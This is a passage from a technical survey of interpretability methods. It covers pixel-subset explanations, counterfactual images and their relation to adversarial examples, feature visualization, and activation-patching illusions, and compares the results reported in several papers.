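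Feng and colleagues favor the second explanation. They compare the remainders to "rubbish examples", Goodfellow and colleagues' term for inputs that belong to no class but still receive a confident prediction. Carter and colleagues favor the first explanation and tested it by training new networks on the remainders alone. If the remainders were meaningless, a new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify the remainders of unseen photographs.

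The new networks did very well. The table gives their percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of input.

| New network | Full images | 5% selected with ResNet20 | 5% selected with ResNet18 | 5% selected with VGG16 | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 51.3 |
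| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the remainders contain valid signals that do not depend on the architecture. The remainders clearly carry information about the class, but much of it seems to have come from the selection, because accuracy in the table depends almost entirely on which network the search used to select the pixels and hardly at all on which network learned from them. A new ResNet20 was more accurate with 5% of each image, selected with ResNet18, than with the full images.

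The new networks may have learned to recover ResNet18's prediction from which pixels were left, because the search selected pixels that supported that prediction for each photograph, including the test photographs. This is possible even though deleting most of a photograph cannot add evidence about what is in it. The new networks' accuracy should then be close to ResNet18's own, as it is. Painting all the kept pixels one color and training on their positions alone would be a good control, but Carter and colleagues do not report one.

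The ImageNet results are also mixed. An Inception v3 trained on a selected tenth of each photograph's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full photographs. But training on a random tenth was enough to reach 64.5%. When the correct class only had to be among the network's top five predictions, the random pixels did slightly better than the selected ones, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

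Retraining therefore shows that a new network can predict the class from the remaining pixels, but not that the original network used those pixels to classify the whole photograph.

One ResNet18 classified remainders with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same remainders. This is consistent with the search exploiting peculiarities of the first network. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that the data contain many usable patterns and that each network learns different ones. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the second network, like the first, had never seen nearly blank images.

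The text remainders transferred much better. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI examples to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. The people who wrote the second sentences in SNLI had habits of wording that reveal the label, and a model can learn to use these without reading the first sentence. It is therefore plausible that models really do rely on single words in SNLI, although artifacts can also transfer between networks.

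Some evidence suggests that small subsets also matter for ordinary performance. In the overinterpretation study, misclassified photographs had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified photographs and would be expected to need more pixels to reach a given threshold. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that some real errors come from a few misleading pixels.

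Changing the model's training gives better evidence for the second explanation. Feng and colleagues continued training their models with an added term that rewarded uncertainty about the remainders. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions went from 77.4% to 78.0%, and it hardly changed on the other two tasks. The models could lose much of their confidence in the remainders without doing worse on normal inputs, which suggests that this confidence was mostly unnecessary. After this training, SQuAD remainders averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and the crowd workers' score on them rose from 32 to 52. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?". Repeating the training with randomly shortened inputs did not make the remainders longer.

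The improvement was smaller on SNLI, where remainders grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words and people's accuracy fell slightly for unrelated sentence pairs. The extra training also produces a different model, so the results cannot prove that the original model ignored the words in its remainders.

For image classifiers, Carter and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell by one percentage point on normal photographs but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. The sufficient subsets also grew. The researchers think that missing pixels disrupt spurious signals. Another likely reason is that a network trained with missing pixels has learned to respond to incomplete images. Averaging several networks increased both accuracy and subset size, perhaps because each network responds to different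 small patterns. Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy had much less effect, raising ResNet18's average subset only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

The order in which words are deleted can be more informative than the words that remain. In one SQuAD example, a paragraph named the practice sites of two football teams, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". The model's confidence barely changed, although a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. The input was still close to an ordinary question, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the model's confidence. The model had evidently found the right answer without relying much on the team's name. It was still about 90% confident when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?", but this is much weaker evidence of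 how it handles normal questions.

### Rewriting images to need fewer bits

Instead of deleting pixels, a search can replace the whole image with a simpler one. Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When less is more*, measure simplicity with Glow, a network trained on tens of millions of small photographs to assign a probability to any image. A more probable image needs fewer bits to store, so the measure is

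bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

where p(x) is the image's probability under Glow and d is the number of color values in it. Researchers had earlier noticed that such networks assign high probability to visually simple images, even ones unlike their training data. This had been a nuisance for detecting unusual inputs, but here it is useful.

In the first version of the method, called SimpleBits, a rewriting network trains together with a classifier. For each batch of photographs, training proceeds as follows:

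1. The rewriting network produces a simplified copy of each photograph.
2. The classifier takes one training step on the copies.
3. The updated classifier tries to classify the original photographs.
4. The rewriting network adjusts to lower the classifier's errors on the originals and the copies, plus λ times the bits needed for the copies.

How far simplification goes depends on the weight λ, and training switches off the penalty on bits for any photograph that the updated classifier handles poorly.

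Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this version on images with known irrelevant content. When each image showed a digit beside a piece of clothing and only the digit mattered, the rewriting network removed most of the clothing. When the task was to tell horizontal from vertical stripes laid over photographs, it kept only the tips of the vertical stripes. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell markedly once the images contained less than about two bits per dimension, and it fell earlier for CIFAR-10 than for simpler datasets. The researchers judged the images by eye and did not test them on other people.

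They do not discuss adversarial solutions as such, but they guard against two related shortcuts. If the classifier only had to recognize the copies, the rewriting network could turn every image of a class into the same picture, so the loss includes the original photographs. They also removed the classifier's normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network. With those layers, the rewriting network could have made an image too faint for a person to see, and the classifier would have restored the contrast.

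The two networks could also, in principle, develop a hidden code, because they train together. Identifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so at two bits per dimension it takes 6,144 bits. A slight tint that revealed the class might therefore add very little to the penalty. An invisible pattern that moves every value up or down by one step would add much more, around one bit per dimension on a smooth image, if the directions looked random. So the penalty should discourage noisy adversarial patterns more than simple codes.

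Schirrmeister and colleagues did not report finding such a code, and their evaluation makes it unlikely that one explains the results. They trained a new classifier on the simplified images and tested it on original photographs, where a private code would not help. The simplified images must therefore have kept a lot of ordinary evidence. They could still contain a code, because the training loss also rewards correct answers on the simplified images.

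A second version explains a classifier that has already been trained. It shrinks the classifier's weights slightly, to simulate undoing part of its training, and searches for a simple image that would push the weights back in much the same direction as the original photograph. The simple image must also give nearly the same prediction as the photograph. The classifier stays frozen, so a jointly learned code cannot develop, but artifacts are still possible.

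Schirrmeister and colleagues used this version to suggest why a classifier had mislabeled certain CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested the suggestions by editing the original photographs. They removed black dots from one, a treetop from another and the color from two more. In all six examples they show, the classifier then gave the correct label. This test doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to a strange simplified image. But the researchers selected the examples, and an edit as broad as removing all color could correct a label for reasons other than the one the simplified image suggested.

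## Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

Schirrmeister and colleagues corrected a classifier's answers by manually editing photographs. Counterfactual explanations, like the one for the refused loan, instead use an automated search to find the smallest change that alters the decision. For an image classifier, the search produces a second image, which the reader compares with the original to see what affected the decision.

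### The distance decides what the search finds

Wachter and colleagues find the altered input x′ for an original input x by solving

minimize over x′: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the explained model, y′ is the output someone wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. They raise λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. With x′ written as x + r, this has the form of Szegedy and colleagues' attack, and Wachter and colleagues themselves call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

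The usefulness of the answer therefore depends mostly on d, and a poor choice causes trouble even with three variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student's counterfactual had a race of −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the same student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7. Scaling each variable by its spread in the data brought the grade average back to 2.9. For general use, they recommend dividing each variable's absolute change by its typical deviation from the median and summing the results, because this tends to change a few variables and leave the rest alone.

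They were much less confident about images. Small changes spread over many pixels seem to take an image slightly outside the space of real photographs, so they warned that a counterfactual must be from a "possible world" as well as close to the original. They did not think counterfactuals would reliably explain images until researchers could describe that space better. A penalty that favors few changes is not enough, because attackers use such penalties too, and a search that may alter only a few pixels could never show that the lighting mattered.

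### Same search, different results?

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argued that the two are different things even if one search can produce both. Imagine a classifier that gives the true answer for every input that has one. The search can still turn a handwritten 3 into the nearest 9, so counterfactuals exist, but nothing can fool this classifier, so adversarial examples do not. Freiesleben's definitions follow from this:

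- A counterfactual to x is an input that gets a different output and lies at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial input to x gets a different output, lies within some chosen distance ε of x, and gets the wrong output according to its true label.

Requiring a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input keeps out irrelevant changes. Suppose a higher salary would have been enough to get a loan, but the search returns a slightly more distant input in which the applicant's gender has also changed. The applicant would conclude that gender had played a part. An attacker doesn't need to keep out irrelevant changes, and may even prefer a larger change because it fools other models more reliably.

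Freiesleben also explains why, when the input is an image, the search mostly finds ones that the classifier gets wrong. Training photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image with a different output is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images.

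Although the definitions of a counterfactual and an adversarial example are clear, an image can satisfy both. For an ordinary image classifier, the closest image that changes the prediction usually does. The objective does not include the true label, so the search provides no way to distinguish the two.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods themselves. They took Wachter and colleagues' search and two well-known attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, and analyzed them on a model whose score is linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b. If s is the target score and λ now weights the distance, the three methods add the following to x:

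- Counterfactual search: (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w
- DeepFool: −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w
- Carlini and Wagner: c · w, where c is the weight on the attack's loss

All three methods move the input along w, differing only in step length. For w = (3, 4), a score of −2 and a target of 0, DeepFool adds (0.24, 0.32), and the counterfactual search with λ = 1 adds about (0.23, 0.31). The paper gives a positive λ at which the results coincide, but by its own step formula they match exactly only as λ approaches zero. Wachter and colleagues' procedure moves toward that limit anyway, since raising the weight on the loss has the same effect as lowering the weight on the distance.

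For the Carlini and Wagner attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the distance between the two results is at most

‖ (s − f(x))/λ · (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − c·I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The bound for DeepFool has + f(x)/‖w‖² · I in place of − c·I. The results tend to be closer for inputs near the decision boundary, and the bounds are looser where the score has a steep gradient.

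Another pair of methods, C-CHVAE and NAE, searches through a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into realistic data. C-CHVAE produces counterfactuals, and NAE is an attack. If they use the same generator and neither has to keep protected features fixed, their objectives are identical. Their results then lie at most L · (r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances they moved from the starting latent code and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance. This bound holds for the outputs of any two codes within those distances of the starting one, so the shared objective is better evidence that the methods are similar.

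Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on records of people's incomes, bail decisions and credit applications, and no result violated a bound. They also ranked the variables by how much each method changed them. For neural networks predicting income and bail, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' search and the two gradient attacks had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with one another. The rankings from the two methods with a generator had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00. Correlations between the two groups were 0.63 to 0.74, so whether a method used a generator predicted its ranking better than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

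Some of this agreement comes from the experimental setup, which used squared-distance measures for every method and let the counterfactual searches change every variable, including those a person cannot change. A search using the distance Wachter and colleagues recommended would probably have looked less like an attack. The study covered only tabular data and did not test whether the new predictions were correct. Its findings are compatible with Freiesleben's account, which concerns what the search returns but does not specify how often it returns an adversarial example.

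### Searching inside a generator

If the trouble is that the search leaves the space of real photographs, one remedy is to let it move only among images that a generator can draw. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do this in a particularly simple way. An encoder E turns the photograph into a latent code z = E(x), and a generator G turns codes back into images. The search then repeats

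z ← z + η · (gradient of f(G(z)) with respect to z)

with a small step size η until the classifier's score passes the target. There is no distance term and so no λ to choose. The reader gets the final image and can also look at every step on the way.

In one example with handwritten digits, a network had classified a 6 as a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified the image as a 6. For faces, Goldwasser and Hooker used the generator StyleGAN3 and CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. A 256-by-256 color photograph has 196,608 values, while the usual latent code for this kind of generator has 512, so searching the latent code leaves far less room for a pattern of tiny changes to individual pixels.

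They also measured what had changed by training a simple predictor for each labeled attribute and comparing its outputs on the original and counterfactual images. This gives a list such as "less lipstick, less makeup". But in one counterfactual for a gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, and the list omitted this because CelebA has no label for hair length.

The size of the improvement is unknown because Goldwasser and Hooker, who wanted the method to be easy to implement, deliberately did not benchmark it against many others. Their examples show one way irrelevant changes can appear in the images. The generator changed the profile, eyes or hair of some faces before the search had started, so a reader comparing the two photographs could mistake a generator error for a reason behind the classifier's decision.

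Using a generator does not fully prevent adversarial examples. NAE, for example, is an attack that searches a latent code in the same way. Some methods train the generator itself to make the change, which adds the risk that it will hide information in the image, as cycle-consistent image translators are known to do.

### Attacking through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an ordinary attack and put a filter in front of the classifier. The filter is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. Their method, ACE, works in two stages:

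1. The search changes the photograph to minimize loss(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x), where F adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and lets the diffusion model remove it again. A fine adversarial pattern should disappear along with the noise, so the search has to find a change that survives.
2. A mask marks where the changed image differs clearly from the original. The diffusion model redraws the marked area, and everything outside it returns to the original photograph.

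The classifier's weights stay fixed. On CelebA, 99.9% of the final images flipped a smile classifier's answer. Jeanneret and colleagues measured realism with FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images that is lower for more similar sets. Their method, ACE, scored 1.27, compared with 3.17 for their earlier method, DiME. But they noted that any method that leaves most pixels unchanged gets a better score. When they instead compared the counterfactuals with photographs of other people, ACE scored 3.97 and DiME 4.89. ImageNet was harder, and with one version of ACE's distance penalty, only 47% of attempts to turn zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse succeeded.

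Images from the first stage still contained visible artifacts, which is one reason the method has a second stage. The search uses a coarse version of the filter, with few steps, to save time. When Jeanneret and colleagues passed the first-stage images through the full filter, the share that flipped the smile classifier fell from 99.8% to 93.4%. The full filter may have removed some real changes, but the drop also suggests that the search had fitted some of its changes to the coarse filter.

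The best evidence for ACE comes from tests with real people. Many counterfactuals that made a face "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's prediction changed from young to old. The counterfactuals for "smiling" raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. The classifier labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup increased its confidence. These tests involved very few people, but no pixel pattern from the search could have influenced them. By Freiesleben's definition, an unsmiling face that the classifier wrongly labels as smiling is adversarial if it is close enough to the original. It is also among the most informative results in the paper, so a wrong label is a poor reason to discard a counterfactual.

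### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

The remaining repair changes the classifier. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image as harmfully as it can within a fixed limit, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly:

minimize the average over (x, y) of max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y)

A classifier trained for adversarial robustness no longer responds to most invisible changes, so a search has to make visible ones. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) applies the search directly to the pixels, without a generator and with a fixed limit on the total change. The search quickly reached very high confidence with an ordinary classifier but added only fine noise, whereas with a robust classifier it added features of the target class. This method is attractive because it does not rely on a second network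 to determine what looks plausible.

The drawback is that the explanation describes a different model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 94.1% of normal photographs correctly and a robust one 87.8%. Under attacks that changed each color value by up to 8/255, their accuracy was 0.7% and 61.6%, respectively. Two networks that respond so differently to small changes are unlikely to rely on the same features, so a bank or hospital that uses the ordinary network learns little from explanations of the robust one.

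The robust network may also ignore features that are meaningful to people. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) found a large overlap between these features and the ones that small changes can disturb. Adversarial training makes a network ignore the features in this overlap along with the meaningless patterns, so its counterfactuals could leave out a meaningful feature that the ordinary network had used.

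One compromise is to use a robust classifier to help explain an ordinary one. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, combined a diffusion model with a robust classifier to keep the search away from trivial changes, which let them explain any ImageNet classifier. The reader cannot easily tell which of the three networks a given change came from. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) does without the robust classifier. Its method first uses another explanation method to choose the region to edit, then discards part of the classifier's gradient and redraws the image with a diffusion model. Any error in the chosen region carries over into the counterfactual.

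### Testing the repaired images

A realistic image that flips the classifier can still be an adversarial example. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's score has small, accidental dips and bumps even among realistic images, and that the search for a minimal change readily finds them. To measure how often this happens, they trained a copy of the classifier from a new random start to imitate its answers, then counted how many of the successful counterfactuals also flipped the copy.

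They compared ACE, DiME, the related method FastDiME, and their own method, SCE. Several of the classifiers had a known flaw. In one dataset, a tag resembling a copyright notice in the corner of the photograph was correlated with smiling, so the classifiers learned to use the tag. In another, all the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from a second. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attempts that flipped the classifier's prediction, and the second is the percentage of those flips that also worked on the copy, both rounded.

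| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond hair | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling, with tag | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| Smiling, with tag (transformer) | 59 / 55 | 90 / 16 | 75 / 11 | 67 / 64 |
| Artificial squares, misleading background | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tissue samples, two hospitals | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

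ACE does very well on the smile task, which the paper introducing it also used, but much worse on flawed classifiers, where an explanation would be most useful. DiME changed the prediction of the first classifier with the tag in 89% of attempts, but only about one in eight of those changes also worked on the copy. All of these methods use a diffusion model, so making images realistic is not enough to rule out adversarial examples.

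SCE's high numbers should be read with some caution. SCE first trains a smoother imitation of the classifier, then takes gradients from the imitation and checks the answers on the original. The copy used in the test is also an imitation, so the test suits SCE particularly well. Freiesleben had earlier warned against using substitute models in explanations, because an explanation, unlike an attack, has to be faithful to the original model. The imitation was clearly necessary in one case, though, because SCE flipped only 2% of the artificial squares without it.

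A second test depends less on this choice. A simulated user who knew the right answers looked at the counterfactuals and supplied new training data to correct the flaws they revealed. For the first classifier with the tag, retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 70% of the errors on photographs without the misleading tag, compared with 38% for ACE, 8% for FastDiME and 3% for DiME. On the tissue samples, SCE removed 22% of the errors, while DiME made the classifier slightly worse. A real user would not know the answers in advance and might do less well, but the ranking suggests that many of the other methods' realistic images did not show what was wrong.

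Newer work has taken up this kind of test. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: the image must be realistic, all realistic images very close to it must get the same new answer, and the change must point straight across the local decision boundary. Since no one can check these conditions directly for photographs, the paper also counts flips that transfer to a substitute model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) contrasts a true and a false counterfactual for a smile classifier. It recommends several counterfactuals per photograph, each ideally changing one concept, so that together they show all the features the classifier uses.

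Insisting on plausible changes can also hide a flaw. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint compression pattern that the generator never draws. No latent code adds the pattern, so the search continues until some visible change, such as a new haircut, flips the answer, and the reader sees that change instead. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) deliberately limits how much "spurious factors" can change, meaning features that merely correlate with the class. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what ought to change, but if the classifier depends on a tag in the corner of the image, the explanation should alter the tag. Bender and colleagues similarly prefer an ugly counterfactual that reveals the feature in use to a beautiful one that does not.

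### Are invisible features real reasons?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) challenged the assumption made so far, that an invisible change is a failure. The paper treats a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · g(x) over images x is clearly positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from using such a feature.

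In their main experiment, they chose a target class for each training photograph, added an invisible change that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and labeled the photograph with it. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", and to a person the whole training set looks mislabeled. A new network trained on these images still did well on normal photographs with the correct labels. Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random target classes, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all photographs of a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give wrong answers on normal photographs. Accuracy was still 33.4%.

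The new network could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs and correlate with the right class there. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that forcing explanations to look sensible to people hides predictive features that the model uses. In their view, explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the model's training changes too, which affects every repair in this section.

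This is a strong argument against dismissing invisible features as noise, but it proves less about a single explanation. If adding a pattern to a photograph changes the classifier's answer, it does not follow that the classifier gave its original answer because the pattern was absent. That answer may have depended on the dog's ears. People may also be able to see such patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine had given to most of the adversarial images they saw.

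Another reply is that only some adversarial examples use real features. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network while a group of similarly trained networks still gave the original answer. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such images, accuracy on normal photographs was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged Nakkiran's result. It does not contradict their claim, which was only that useful invisible features exist.

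Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each type is. They trained four more networks from different random starts and measured how much an attack on the first network changed the average output of the other four. They divided this change by the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes. A value near 1 suggests that the attack altered features all the networks use, and a value near 0 suggests that it exploited a quirk of the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. For an ordinary network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each color value could change by up to 3/255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

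Those figures are a problem for defining a counterfactual as the smallest change, because the smallest changes are the most likely to be bugs. A search that allows somewhat larger changes is more likely to find a feature of the data, though a person may still be unable to see it. The measure depends on networks from different random starts learning the same features, which may not happen for every design. Crawford and colleagues expect many cases to fall between the two types.

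They also found an easier check. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored the attacked images, as they had the training photographs. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Those made to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. The same check on a counterfactual image needs no second classifier and can expose a bug, but a change that relies on an invisible feature of the data would pass.

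## Searches that explain a network's internal parts

A search can also try to explain one part inside a network instead of the network's answer. Each layer of a network turns the input into an activation, a vector with one number for each of the layer's units. Researchers search for what a unit responds to, or for the direction in a layer's activations that carries a certain piece of information. The network stays frozen during these searches, so they can produce artifacts just as searches for masks can. These artifacts are harder to notice, because a person can compare a mask with the photograph but can't check a direction among thousands of numbers by looking at it.

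### Images that excite one unit

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image to work out what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network processes these images the same way it processes photographs.

They visualized units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each unit there stands for one known class. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the researchers ranked the units by their response to each image and measured how closely the rankings for different images matched. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the typical match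 between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the match between photographs of different classes.

Visualizations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the image for "cat" had about as little in common with photographs of cats as photographs of pizza or airplanes did. Scores rose only in the last third.

Low scores in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualization can have unusual colors and textures and still show a cat. Low scores in the middle layers are more serious, because earlier research described units there as detecting parts of objects. The rise in scores near the end is weak evidence for the method, since the search selected the images for their effect on the last layer. The test covered one network and one popular visualization method, and it does not settle how well visualizations describe units in the middle of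 a network.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks designed to produce misleading visualizations. One design adds a small detector that distinguishes photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, an altered unit responds as it did before, but otherwise it responds to a pattern the designer chose, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

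Their second design needs no detector. Visualizations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so an added unit with a high threshold can stay inactive for every photograph and still largely determine the search's result. With this design, all 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change. The researchers doubt that such sabotage is common, but the difference in activation that the design exploits already exists in ordinary networks.

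Even a perfect search would provide little information about a unit, because it would find only the images that produce the highest and lowest responses. Two units can share both images while one responds strongly to almost every other image and the other to almost none. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for a general neural network, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a better prediction of the unit's response to a new image than guessing the midpoint between the two responses. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much more regular. Still, it supports their advice to use visualizations to explore ideas about a unit and other evidence to confirm them.

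### Directions that combine two unrelated effects

Activation patching tests whether a part of a network affects its output by copying that part's activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one layer's activation, and inserts it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the layer probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

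Subspace patching replaces only part of the activation, in the simplest case its value along one direction. If a and b are the activations in the two runs and v is a direction of length 1, the second run continues with

b + (v·a − v·b) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction v by gradient descent. It adjusts v until the swap changes the output as required, so it evaluates v using the same model it is meant to explain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this search can succeed with a direction that the model does not use.

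Two units are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first unit is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second unit is 0 for both landmarks, and the network normally gets its answers by another route, but it would answer "Paris" if this unit were 1. The activations are therefore a = (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and b = (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is 0 in both cases.

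The direction halfway between them is v = (1, 1)/√2. The values along it are v·a = 1/√2 and v·b = −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1), and b becomes (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer changes to "Paris". The search has combined a "causally disconnected" direction, whose value differs between the inputs, with a "dormant" one, which can change the output but normally stays inactive. A researcher who saw only the changed answer would conclude that v carries the landmark's location.

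Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some of the model's attention heads, which move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP layer between these two groups of heads, a block of 3,072 units, had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

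DAS nevertheless found a direction in the MLP layer that appeared to carry the signal. The researchers compared it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each block adds its output to and later blocks read from. The table's second column gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

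| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

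The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the copying heads. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones about 0.03.

An MLP layer can contain many disconnected directions. This one reduces its 3,072 units to 768 output numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in almost every MLP layer that lies between two parts exchanging information through the residual stream. Their most convincing evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so that effect could not have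 come from anything the layer had learned.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT2-XL, when they changed its answers about facts. Other researchers had noticed that ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one layer's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The pattern helps explain this. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble patches along a single direction, and that those patches had almost no effect without their disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

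### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the directions as an ordinary feature of how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues' main argument uses a tiny network from the original paper. For an input x, its three units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 times the second plus the third, which equals x. The third unit obviously carries the input. Patching along the sum of the first two units changes the output exactly as patching the third unit does, and Makelov and colleagues present that direction as the illusion. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, only 20% of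 its effect remained, so the test rejected the obvious explanation.

That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction, which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The patching formula requires a length of 1, so the direction should be (0, 2, 1)/√5. If the input changes by d, the patch then adds (0, 0.4d, 0.2d) and the output changes by 2 × 0.4d + 0.2d = d, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the result worse. The test still cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, because the supposed illusion reduces to the same rescaled direction and also keeps its full effect. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial here, because a rotation of the three units makes the supposedly illusory direction look like the obvious one.

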